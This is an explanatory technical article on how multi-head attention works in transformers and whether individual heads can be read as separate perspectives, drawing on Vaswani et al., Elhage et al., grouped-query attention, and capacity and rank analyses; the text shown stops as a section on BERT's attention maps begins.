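# Multi-head attention in transformers, and whether its heads can be read as separate perspectives

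## How queries, keys, values and multiple heads work

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, by letting each position draw on information from other positions through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and it has since become the usual basis of large language models. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel on the same sequence, each with its own learned weights. Each operation is called an attention head, and together they make up multi-head attention.

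Introductions to multi-head attention often describe heads as parallel perspectives on a text. One head might follow the grammar, for example, while another keeps track of names. Researchers who study how these models work internally have reason to hope this description is right, because it would mean the models have parts with separate jobs. Whether it is right is largely an empirical question, but the arithmetic of a head already answers part of it and limits what the description could mean.

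### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The base version of the 2017 model used 512 numbers per token. Muse Glimmer, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, uses 6,656 (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026).

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings information in from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so the vector at a given position is a running total: the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this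 running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the top of the stack a language model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that might come next. (Models also rescale the vectors at each layer, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their equations because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights.)

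### One head, step by step

Each head in a layer has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. When the layer updates the token at position i, whose current vector is x_i, the head computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. For every position j that the token may draw on, including its own, the head also computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. All three are shorter than the vectors they come from, with 64 numbers instead of 512 in the 2017 base model.

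The usual explanation is a useful mnemonic: the query represents what a token is looking for, the key what a position offers, and the value what that position passes on if the query and key match. However, training does not require a query to mean anything a person could put into words.

The head takes the dot product of token i's query with the key at each position j, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in the query, to get the score of position j for token i.

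Dot products are divided by √d_k to keep the scores from growing with d_k, the number of entries in a query or key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has mean 0 and variance d_k, as Vaswani and colleagues work out, so with 64 entries a typical score is about 8 away from zero. The scores are then exponentiated, which gives two scores that differ by 8 weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. If there are only two positions, the favoured one has a weight of 0.9997, and a small change in its score changes that weight by about 0.0003 times as much, so training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust. After division by √64 = 8, the same two scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the factor is about 0.2. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this loss of signal explained why unscaled dot products did worse than a rival scoring method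 when d_k was large. Shazeer (2019) points out in *Fast Transformer Decoding* that the division does not change what a head can compute, because the projection matrices could absorb the constant.

In a model that writes text from left to right, a token must not draw on later tokens, since those are what the model is learning to predict. The head therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that it becomes zero when exponentiated. The 2017 translation model applied this mask in its decoder, which produced the translation, but not in its encoder, which read the source sentence.

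A softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern for token i, and a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Last, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

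Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it cannot give every position zero weight when a text contains nothing relevant to it. It can still add almost nothing to the output by putting most of its weight on a position whose value vector is near zero. A large attention weight alone is therefore weak evidence that much information moved.

### Many heads, one sum

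A layer runs this procedure h times, with h different sets of matrices, and must then merge h short outputs into one update for the residual stream. The 2017 paper does so by concatenation. It lays the outputs end to end, which with 8 heads of 64 numbers gives a vector of 512, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix:

MultiHead = Concat(head_1, …, head_h) W^O

On paper the last multiplication seems to stir the heads together. It does no such thing. Cut the matrix into h blocks, one for each head's stretch of the long vector. Multiplying the long vector by the whole matrix gives exactly the same result as multiplying each head's output r by that head's own block and then adding (here with vectors as columns, so that the matrix moves to the left):

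W_O [r^1; r^2; …; r^h] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^h r^h

Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this identity. Shazeer had already described the layer the same way, as projecting each head's output and then summing the results. Implementations still concatenate the outputs because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

Each attention head adds one term to the residual stream. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them adds to it, so none receives another's output, and removing one does not change what the others in that layer compute. Heads in later layers read the stream with these terms added, so an earlier head's output can change where a later head attends and what it passes on, which is how heads work in combination.

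A later layer also receives only the sum, without labels showing which head contributed what. If two heads write along the same directions of the residual stream, their contributions blend. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads can easily write to different directions, because each works in 64 or 128 dimensions while the stream has hundreds or thousands. But trained heads may not always do so.

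### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Write out a head's arithmetic in full and its four matrices reduce to two products. Leaving the scaling aside, the score between positions i and j is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

so the query and key matrices only ever act through their product. With a_ij for the weights, and W_O for the head's own block of the output matrix, the term that the head adds at position i is

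W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

and the value and output matrices likewise act only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that computes the scores the QK circuit: it determines where the head attends. The other part is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form the information arrives.

In the basic design, rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the individual numbers in a query have no fixed meaning. The meaning lies in which pairs of vectors in the residual stream score highly together.

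The two circuits are separate enough that researchers can run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model with attention layers but no feed-forward layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, which makes it much easier to analyze.

Because a head's QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that makes correct phrases more likely can also make wrong ones more likely. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on which preposition attended to it, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that such bugs are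 common in the weights of one-layer models.

OV circuits vary a good deal in what they do. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 were significantly engaged in copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token coming next. They measured copying by the share of positive eigenvalues in the OV matrix, expanded to map input tokens to output tokens, which they consider strong evidence but not proof. They also saw hints of heads that attend to the current token and write out its negative, perhaps to clear space in the residual stream, a function it would be odd to call a perspective on the text.

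Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, redescribes the circuits in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents one property of the text. On this account, a head that attends to the preceding token turns the feature X at that token into a different feature, "the previous token was X", at the current token. An attention map, a picture of a head's pattern over some sentence, would show that the head attends to the preceding token but not how it changes the feature, because the map leaves out the OV circuit.

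### "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog"

A small calculation for the word "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" shows what a second head can add. The values are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "man" and (0, 0) for "bites", wherever each word stands, so they carry no information about position. The scores, already scaled and listed in order of position, depend only on position.

A single head with scores (2, 0, 2) attends equally to the word before and the word after. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. In "dog bites man" the output is 0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.06 × (0, 0) + 0.47 × (0, 1), or (0.47, 0.47). In "man bites dog" the same products are added in the opposite order, so the output is the same. Later parts of the network could not determine who bit whom from this head alone.

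If the layer has two heads, with scores (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), each head puts 0.96 of its weight on one neighbour and about 0.02 on each of the other two positions. One head's output therefore comes mainly from the preceding word, and the other's mainly from the following word.

| Set-up at "bites" | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| One head, scores (2, 0, 2) | (0.47, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.47) |
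| Two heads, scores (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), outputs end to end | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02, 0.96) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.96, 0.02) |
| The same two heads, outputs added with identical output blocks | (0.98, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.98) |

The second row preserves the order, but the third shows how it can be lost. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so even when the heads have different attention patterns, the order reaches the residual stream only if their blocks of the output matrix also differ, so that "the word before" and "the word after" are written in different directions.

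Nor does the calculation prove that order needs two heads. A single head keeps it too, provided that it weights the neighbours unequally. Scores of (3, 0, 2) give (0.71, 0.26) for one sentence and (0.26, 0.71) for the other. What one head cannot do is deliver both neighbours separately. Its output is one weighted sum, and when the two values can vary freely, no linear map recovers both of them from it. (The reason that Vaswani and colleagues gave for having several heads is a close relative: averaging gets in the way.)

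Whether values carry information about position depends on the model. The 2017 model added a position encoding to each token's vector before the first layer, so its values could carry position unless W_V removed it. Many recent models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The formulas in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) apply the rotation to keys but not to values, much as in the example. Even then, an earlier layer may have added position information to the residual stream, and values in later layers can include it.

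Finally, "bites" must be able to attend to words that follow it, as in the encoder of the 2017 model. Under a causal mask, "bites" could attend to the first noun but not the second, and the ambiguity would arise at a later token, such as the full stop.

### Why heads differ at all

In a real model, nobody assigns jobs to the heads as the example does. The heads start from different random numbers. This randomness is essential because two heads that started with the same four matrices would compute the same output, receive the same correction at each training step and remain identical, unless noise that affected them separately made them differ.

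Training then adjusts all the matrices to reduce the model's error at predicting tokens, and the usual measure of error has no term for heads. *Muse Glimmer 30B* states the exact objective used to train one model, Muse Glimmer. For the first 95% of pre-training, the objective is only to match the probabilities predicted by a larger model, Muse Spark. For the last 5%, it is only to give high probability to the token that actually came next. Both objectives depend on the network's final output. Neither has a term that compares one of the model's 1,664 heads (52 layers of 32) with another, so neither directly rewards heads for differing.

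Training can indirectly reward differences between heads. If one head duplicates another and the model could predict better with something else in its place, training may well change it. But if having two nearly identical heads helps prediction, training will keep them that way. Random initial weights also make heads different from the first step, so a difference between two heads of a trained model is, by itself, very weak evidence for a division of labour.

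### Heads that share keys and values

In the original design, each head has its own key and value matrices. Most recent open models change this for speed. A model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It must load this store, called the KV cache, for every new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Shazeer proposed multi-query attention as a remedy. Each head in a layer keeps its own queries and its own block of the output matrix, but all the heads share a single set of keys and values. He trained English–German translation models with 8 heads per layer, and widened the feed-forward layers of the variants so that every model had 211 million parameters. On a batch of 1,024 sentences, the time for one decoding step fell from 47 milliseconds to 3.9. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations,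 barely changed, going from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set.

In another row of his results, a model with one ordinary head per layer scored 25.8 BLEU. Eight attention patterns sharing one set of values came much closer to the score of eight complete heads than the single head did. This suggests that much of the benefit of multiple heads comes from attending to several positions at once and writing the results separately, and less from each head having its own values. The evidence is weak, because the models were small and the gaps were under one BLEU point.

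Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA*, a compromise that has since spread. It divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. This is the same as multi-query attention when there is only one group, and the same as the original design when every head has its own group. They tested it by converting a trained model, T5 XXL. They averaged the key matrices within each group, and likewise the value matrices, then continued training for 5% of the original pre-training steps. Across seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks, the original model averaged 47.2 points at 1.51 seconds per sample, the version with 8 groups averaged 47.1 at 0.28 seconds, and the multi-query version averaged 46.6 at 0.24 seconds.

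It is a little surprising that averaging the heads' key and value matrices works, because if each head's keys and values were entirely its own, the mean should be of little use. Yet in a test on a smaller T5, the mean performed better than one head's matrices kept intact, and both beat random initialization. The grouped version of T5 XXL performed reasonably even before further training, though the multi-query version did not. Some of what separate heads read from a token must therefore overlap, even if further training accounts for part of the recovered performance. When Ainslie and colleagues trained multi-query models from scratch, the loss spiked frequently during pre-training, and the models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs.

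Heads in the same group share a key matrix and a value matrix, but their QK and OV circuits differ. They all receive the same value vector from a given token, but they can weight it differently and write it in different directions. The two heads at "bites" already use the same values, and they could share keys too. If the three positions have the keys (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), the queries (4, 0) and (0, 4) produce the scores that the example needs.

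Grouped-query attention is now the common choice among open models. *PeekKV* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, according to *QK-Wanda* (2026), so four query heads share each key-value head. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs with entries up to November 2026, gives the same figures for IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1, and 24 query heads to 8 key-value heads for Inkling 2 Mini. Muse Glimmer shares each key-value head among more query heads, with 32 query heads to 2 key-value heads. Developers choose the number of key-value heads by testing. JetBrains chose 4 for its coding model Mellum2 because 8 slowed the model too much and 2 hurt its benchmark results, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

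Some designs have moved further from the original, and "head" does not always mean the same thing in them. Tencent's Hy4, in Raschka's catalogue, uses latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes multi-query attention over compressed entries, each of which represents a block of tokens and serves as both key and value. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also shares keys and values across layers. In the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of 64 layers have attention heads of the kind described here. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which maintains a running summary of the text instead of computing weights over stored positions.

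It is debatable whether sharing keys and values helps or hinders the study of heads. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), which examines models with 28 query heads to 4 key-value pairs per layer, counts having fewer keys and values to analyse as an advantage. That is a fair point, but it also means that any finding about one head's keys or values applies to its whole group.

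### Five claims in one description

Calling heads "perspectives" makes five claims at once, and people readily cite evidence for one as evidence for the rest. Each claim needs a separate test.

1. Heads attend to different positions. This concerns the QK circuit, and attention patterns test it directly: run the model on many texts and measure how far the patterns of two heads diverge. It is the easiest claim to confirm and the least informative, given that random starting weights already make heads differ. Some newer designs also restrict the difference. In the method of *CISA* (2026), for instance, all the heads of a group read the same selected chunks of text and differ only in how they weight the tokens inside them.

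2. Heads carry different information. Here the OV circuit matters. Two heads may attend to the same noun while one passes on its gender and the other whether it is plural. Or, like the pair at "bites", they may attend to different words and pass on the same sort of thing. A test has to examine the vectors that the heads write, because an attention map looks the same either way.

3. Each head has a stable role. A role is a short description of what a head does that is meant to predict its behaviour on new text. "Attends to the previous token" qualifies if the head does so in sentences that nobody consulted when writing the description. Choosing ten sentences in which a head links verbs to their objects, and then announcing that it links verbs to their objects, tests nothing. A polysemantic head, one that carries out several unrelated behaviours, fails this claim however cleanly it performs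 each of them.

4. The model depends on the head for that role. The direct test is ablation: remove the head's term from the sum, or replace it with its average over many texts, and see what the model gets wrong. A head can have a perfectly stable role and still make no difference when it goes, because others cover for it. Elhage and colleagues mention the mirror image of this, a head that shows no response to some token only because another head already attends to that token and does the same job.

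5. Heads can be understood one at a time. The additive form makes this tempting, since the layer's output really is a sum of separate terms. But separate terms need not make sense separately. One head may write a vector that another largely cancels, or two may each write half of something that later layers use only when both halves arrive. An earlier head may supply the very information that determines where a later one attends, and an account of the later head alone would then leave out the interesting part. Shared keys tie heads together more literally still: as *QK-Wanda* notes, deleting a query weight changes one head, while deleting a key weight changes every head that uses that key, which in Llama 3.1-8B means four.

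## The 2017 translation model and the reasons for its eight heads

The idea that heads process a text in different ways is as old as multi-head attention. Vaswani and colleagues explained in two sentences that several heads let a model attend to information "from different representation subspaces at different positions", whereas with a single head "averaging inhibits this". Later in the paper they wrote that "individual attention heads clearly learn to perform different tasks", and presented this as a side benefit that might make such models easier to interpret.

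The remark about tasks describes what training actually produced, so it needs separate evidence from the remark about averaging, which concerns what a head can compute.

### Averaging and subspaces

As the "bites" example showed, two heads can separately deliver words that a single head would average together. Heads may also read different parts of a token's vector, called subspaces. For a verb, one head might attend to the subject and keep the directions that carry number, while another attends to the object and keeps the directions that carry meaning. Each of these sets of directions is a subspace. In the base model, each head reads a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, while the full vector has 512.

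Averaging is a problem only when the token vectors are too short for the sequence. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu et al., 2026) shows that if the vectors grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, a model with one head can memorise the whole input and leave the rest of the computation to the feed-forward network. Vectors that long are impractical in real models, so averaging is still a practical argument for using several heads. The argument shows that several heads could be useful in this way, but not that trained heads work like this.

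### The pictures

To support their claim that the heads learn different tasks, Vaswani and colleagues printed attention maps from the fifth of the encoder's six layers. In one map, many of the heads link the word "making" to distant words that complete the phrase "making ... more difficult". In another, two heads link "its" to what it refers to, with very sharp weights. A last pair of maps shows two heads whose patterns seem to follow the structure of the sentence in different ways. In the caption, they repeat that the heads clearly learned different tasks.

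These are selected examples. The base model has 144 heads across 18 attention layers (one in each encoder layer and two in each decoder layer), and Vaswani and colleagues do not report how many heads or sentences they looked through. They also do not count how often the heads for "its" attend to the right noun in other sentences. Without that count, "resolves pronouns" is a guess about what these heads do. They might just as well attend to the nearest prominent noun, which is the same word in many sentences.

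Two of the pictures also fit the idea of separate perspectives rather badly. In one, many heads attend from "making" to the same distant phrase, and in the other, two heads attend from "its" in a similar way. At face value, this is evidence that the heads do the same thing. But they may copy different information from the same words, which an attention map cannot show.

### From one head to thirty-two

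The paper's better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaswani and colleagues trained the base model with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer. They made each head narrower as the number of heads rose, which kept the combined width of a layer's heads at 512 and the amount of computation constant.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports each model's BLEU score on English-to-German translation. BLEU measures the overlap between a model's translation and reference translations in short word sequences, usually one to four words long. Scores run from 0 to 100, with a penalty for translations that are too short. The paper also reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would match the model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

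| Heads per layer | Numbers per query, key and value | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 |

One head does worst, and 32 do worse than 8 or 16, so eight was a reasonable choice but not a special one. The differences are modest. Going from eight heads to one lowers the score by 0.9 points, while going from six layers to two lowers it by 2.1. The table gives a single score for each setting and does not show how much it would vary if training were repeated, so a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 means little by itself. The drop to one head is more trustworthy because Shazeer's single-head model in 2019 also scored 0.9 points below his eight-head model, although he kept the size constant in a different way.

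The experiment changes two things at once, because adding heads also makes each head narrower. Another part of the same table helps a little to separate the two effects. With eight heads and values kept at 64 numbers, cutting the queries and keys to 32 numbers lowered BLEU to 25.4, and cutting them to 16 lowered it to 25.1. The models with 16 and 32 heads used keys of those same widths and scored 25.8 and 25.4. So at a given key width the model with more heads did better, though it also had more key numbers in total. Vaswani and colleagues instead took the lower scores as a sign that matching queries to keys is hard and that something more elaborate than a dot product might do it better.

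These results give little evidence about the roles of individual heads, because BLEU scores the whole model. A model with sixteen heads could score 25.8 whether each head had its own role, two heads shared each of eight roles, or the heads had no roles that anyone could describe. Each model in the table was also trained from scratch with its own number of heads, so the comparison does not show how much a trained model depends on any one head. Removing heads after training is a separate experiment, with rather different results.

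### Does a head read only part of a token?

The claim about subspaces is in one sense true by construction, because a matrix that turns 512 numbers into 64 must ignore some directions. A stronger claim is that the heads therefore pick up different information. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* and concluded the opposite.

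Schlag and colleagues trained models with the dimensions of the 2017 base model on mathematics problems, read character by character, rather than on translation. They drew 100 random samples and took the 512-number state from the encoder's last layer, along with the 64-number value vector that each head computed from it. For each head, they fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to rebuild the full state from the value vector alone. The mean squared error, averaged over heads, was about 0.009 for the ordinary transformer and 0.017 for a variant they had designed. Normalisation keeps the length of a state near √512, which makes the average squared entry about 1, so an error of 0.009 is a little under 1% of that average. They concluded that a head captures nearly all the information in the token it attends to.

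If they are right, heads differ in which positions they take information from but hardly at all in what information they take. That would not affect the claim about positions, but it would seriously weaken the claim that heads carry different information.

A hundred samples is not many for this fit. Each of the 512 predicted numbers has 65 adjustable coefficients, enough to account for about 65% of the variance in 100 samples of pure noise. That would still leave an error of about 35%, far above the 1% found here. Schlag and colleagues mention no test on samples kept out of the fitting. Under textbook assumptions, with independent samples and normally distributed errors, an error of 0.009 on the fitted samples corresponds to roughly 0.075 on new ones, so the reconstruction would probably have been worse on new data but still good.

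A more serious problem is that the result may reflect the states rather than the heads. An affine map from 64 numbers can only produce points on a flat 64-dimensional slice of the 512-dimensional space, so a nearly perfect reconstruction means that the sampled states already lay close to such a slice. The small sample made this more likely, because any 100 points vary in at most 99 directions. If states vary in so few directions, almost any projection to 64 numbers preserves them, including a random one. A comparison with random projections would have shown whether the trained value matrices preserved the states any better, but Schlag and colleagues do not report one. The states of a model reading arithmetic in an alphabet of 72 symbols may also be simpler than those of a model reading ordinary prose.

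Squared error depends mostly on the directions in which states vary a lot. Whether a noun is plural might account for a very small share of the variance, so one head could preserve it and another lose it while both reconstructed 99% of the state. Later layers also may not use all the information a value vector contains. After this test, I would not rest the claim about subspaces on the 2017 paper, but the test does not refute the claim.

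The same paper contains an argument for several heads that does not require them to read different information. Compare the expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that in one layer a attends to b and c attends to d, and that in the next layer some other position attends equally to a and c. That position receives the average of their contents, which combines a, b, c and d in a single sum. If a had attended to d and c to b, the sum would be the same. A model with one head per layer and no nonlinearity in between could not distinguish the two expressions. This is the "dog bites man" problem again, one layer further up. With two heads, one can fetch the contents of a and the other those of c, and they can write them in different directions, even if both carry the same kind of information.

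### Several heads for a single target

Averaging and the confusion of expressions both arise because a token needs information from more than one place. Adler (2025, revised 2026) argues in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that several heads help even when every token has only one place to attend to.

Adler's task has m items and m′ directed relations between them, for example from "Paris" to "France". The layer must store the relations in its weights. Then, given any selection of the items as a context, it must find which other items in the context each item is related to. In the case that matters most here, each item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one item. Adler considers only the queries and keys of attention, not the values. The budget is the total number of key entries per token, D_K = h × d_k, where h is the number of heads and d_k is the width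 of each key.

One head is enough when the token vectors are one-hot, meaning that each has as many entries as there are items, with a 1 in the item's own place and zeros elsewhere. Each item gets a random signature, a string of +1s and −1s. Its key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. With signatures of 256 numbers, the dot product with the right target is exactly 256. For a wrong target, the +1s and −1s mostly cancel, leaving a score typically around 16 in size. A threshold of 128 is eight standard deviations above the mean wrong score, which is zero. The signature length only has to grow with the logarithm of m.

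Real models have many more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in each vector, so the vectors have to overlap. Two random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.036 in size, so a head that looks up one item's signature also picks up a faint copy of every other signature it stores. If a single head stores 50,000 items, the squared sizes of these copies add up to about 65, compared with 1 for the signature it was looking up. If it stores only 768 of the items, they add up to about 1.

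This is Adler's reason for having many heads. Divide the relations into blocks and give each head one block, and each head has less to confuse. In the analysis, the dominant noise in a head that handles B targets grows like

(B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

where d_model is the length of a token's vector, while the score of the right target grows like d_k. For one head to handle all m items, its width must therefore grow like (m/d_model)² log m. With m/d_model heads of d_model targets each, the total width only has to grow like (m/d_model) log m. For 50,000 items and 768 dimensions that means about 65 heads, and a total width smaller by a factor of about 65, leaving constants aside.

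Splitting works only because the layer does not add up the heads' scores. If it did, many narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head with their queries and keys concatenated. In Adler's main model, the layer takes the highest score that any head gives to a pair of items. A real layer applies a softmax within each head. Adler proves a similar result for softmax, with an extra factor of log m. The model in that proof also has no values, and it adds up the heads' attention weights. The head that stores the relation puts nearly all its weight on the target, while the others spread theirs about evenly over the context, so they interfere little if the context is long enough.

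Adler points out that the estimate for a single head applies only to this way of building the weights, and a single head built more efficiently might need less. Even a very wide single head falls short on some tasks. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye et al., 2026) studies a problem on directed graphs. Training reliably found solutions with one head when the graphs had no cycles. When they had cycles, models with one head struggled, but training reliably found solutions with two.

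### How much width a list of relations needs

Adler also proves a lower bound on the total width:

D_K = Ω((m′/d_model) log(m²/m′))

The Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". The simplest version of the proof is a counting argument. A layer's query and key matrices contain 2 × d_model × D_K numbers. If each number holds a fixed number of bits, the layer has a limited number of possible settings. There are about m² ordered pairs of items, and the number of ways to choose m′ of them has a logarithm of roughly m′ log(m²/m′). A layer that can store any such list needs at least one setting for each. A second proof replaces the assumption about bits with the assumptions that the weights are bounded and that right and wrong pairs differ by a fixed margin.

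With 50,000 items, one target each and vectors of 768 numbers, m′/d_model is about 65 and the base-2 logarithm of 50,000 is about 15.6, so their product is roughly 1,000. In the common layout, where the widths of a layer's heads add up to the length of the token vector, the layer's total head width would be 768. The bound leaves the constant open, so this comparison doesn't show that the layer is too small. If every weight holds 16 usable bits, the count shows only that D_K must be at least about 35. The calculation is best taken as showing that twice as many relations need about twice the width.

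The bound limits the layer's total width regardless of how many heads share it, so the case for many heads depends on the argument about interference and on experiments.

### What Adler's experiments found

For the main experiments, Adler trained query and key matrices on random one-target relations among 64 to 512 items. Each item had a fixed random vector of 16 to 64 numbers, and each context contained 16 items. A model succeeded if its F1 score, which accounts for both missed relations and false alarms, was at least 0.99 out of 1. As the total width grew, performance jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range. The smallest width that worked closely followed the predicted (m log m)/d_model, with a fitted slope of 1.19. The best number of heads rose roughly in line with m/d_model, and the heads in the best models were only 5 to 24 numbers wide. With 256 items and vectors of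 32 numbers, a single head did not reach 0.99 at any width tried.

When Adler gave the items more than one target, the required width depended on the number of relations, not the number of items. Several heads still had an advantage when Adler added a softmax and, in a separate test, values. As the theory predicts, the advantage shrank when there was little overlap, and a single head was competitive with 64 items and vectors of 32 numbers.

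The most realistic test used a complete transformer layer and the token vectors of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Adler froze the vectors and restricted the vocabulary to 6,144 common tokens. The layer had to recall a token's stored successor and then find that successor's partner in the prompt. Each pair of partners shared a single position, so the layer never needed to attend to two places. Several heads performed better than one at every total width from 64 to 512.

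At total widths of 256 and above, some single-head runs collapsed to almost zero accuracy and the rest got stuck at around 0.81. A wider head can represent everything a narrower one can, because it can ignore the extra width, so the collapse must be a failure of training, as Adler partly acknowledges. Some of the advantage of using several heads in this experiment may therefore come from easier training rather than greater capacity.

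The model is also idealised in other ways. It has one layer, whereas a real model can find a target in several steps. Its relations are random, and the lower bound covers every possible list of relations, including lists with no pattern. Much of what attention does in language is more regular. For example, "attend to the previous token" is one rule that covers many pairs of words, and a layer that uses position does not need to store each pair. Nobody knows how many arbitrary relations between tokens a language model has to store in one layer, so we cannot use the theory to work out how many heads the model needs.

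If interference is nonetheless a large part of the reason for having many heads, that weakens the case for reading them as separate perspectives. Adler's construction divides the items among heads arbitrarily. Each head attends to different targets, so it passes the easiest of the five tests, but the only accurate description of its role would be a list of 768 pairs. A trained model might still put related pairs in the same head, but the capacity argument doesn't require this.

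### Heads that are too narrow

Interference is a reason to use many small heads, but such heads are limited in what they can express. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, noted that a head computes all its scores from queries and keys of d_k numbers each. For a text of n tokens, the scores form an n × n table whose rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d_k.

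They prove that if d_k equals the length of the token vectors and is at least n, then for any text whose token vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights produces any attention pattern with positive entries. If d_k is smaller than n, some patterns are impossible. In their example, two tokens have the single numbers 1 and 0 as their vectors. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights, so both of its scores are 0 and its attention is always split 0.5 and 0.5. In a larger model, a head likewise splits a token's attention evenly if its query matrix maps that token's vector to zero.

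Bhojanapalli and colleagues also looked at trained versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer text encoder from Google with vectors of 1,024 numbers. With 8, 16 and 32 heads and the same number of parameters, it scored 90.89, 90.61 and 90.45 F1 on SQuAD, a question-answering test. Eight heads have 128 numbers each, which matches the 128-token texts used for most of the pre-training, so the decline begins about where the theorem predicts. The decline is small but larger than the reported spread between runs. They also found that using fewer, wider heads did not improve performance.

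Their remedy was to fix the width of each head and let the number of heads vary. With heads of 128 numbers and token vectors of 512, going from 8 heads to 32 raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95. This comparison favors the 32-head model because the parameter count also grew, from 168 to 319 million. In a language-modelling test with matched parameter counts, models with fixed-width heads and token vectors of 256 numbers beat ordinary models with vectors of 512.

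The theorem applies to one text at a time and requires that a head be able to produce every possible attention pattern with exact weights, which is more than a model usually needs. Large language models work with heads of 64 or 128 numbers even on texts of many thousands of tokens. But some useful patterns do require wide heads. One is attending to whichever token is most similar to the current one, counting every direction of the vector. The score is then the dot product of the two full vectors, and *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that a narrow head cannot represent it. The paper also reports that transformers of various sizes failed to learn regression from examples in the prompt unless their heads were nearly as wide as the input. Adding narrow heads does not always make up for this. *Quality over Quantity in Attention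 Layers*, presented at a 2025 conference, describes a function based on finding the nearest neighbour that a single full-width head can represent for a text of any length, and proves that the width of heads can matter greatly even when there are very many of them.

Adler's relations are less demanding because the right target only has to stand out from the rest, though heads can still be too narrow for them. In the test with GPT-2's vectors, four or eight heads usually did best, but eight were too many when the total width was 64, which left each head only 8 numbers.

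In the 2017 table, the best head count lies between one and very many. This would be expected if interference favors more heads and narrowness favors fewer, but it would be equally expected if one head does badly because of averaging rather than interference. Translation results can't distinguish interference from averaging, because a word in a sentence often needs information from several others. Adler's single-target tasks can distinguish them, and several heads still do better there, though only in models with one layer.

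## Grammatical relations in BERT's attention maps

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) counted how often each attention head in Google's text encoder BERT behaved the same way across sentences, a count that the 2017 attention pictures lacked. The paper used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

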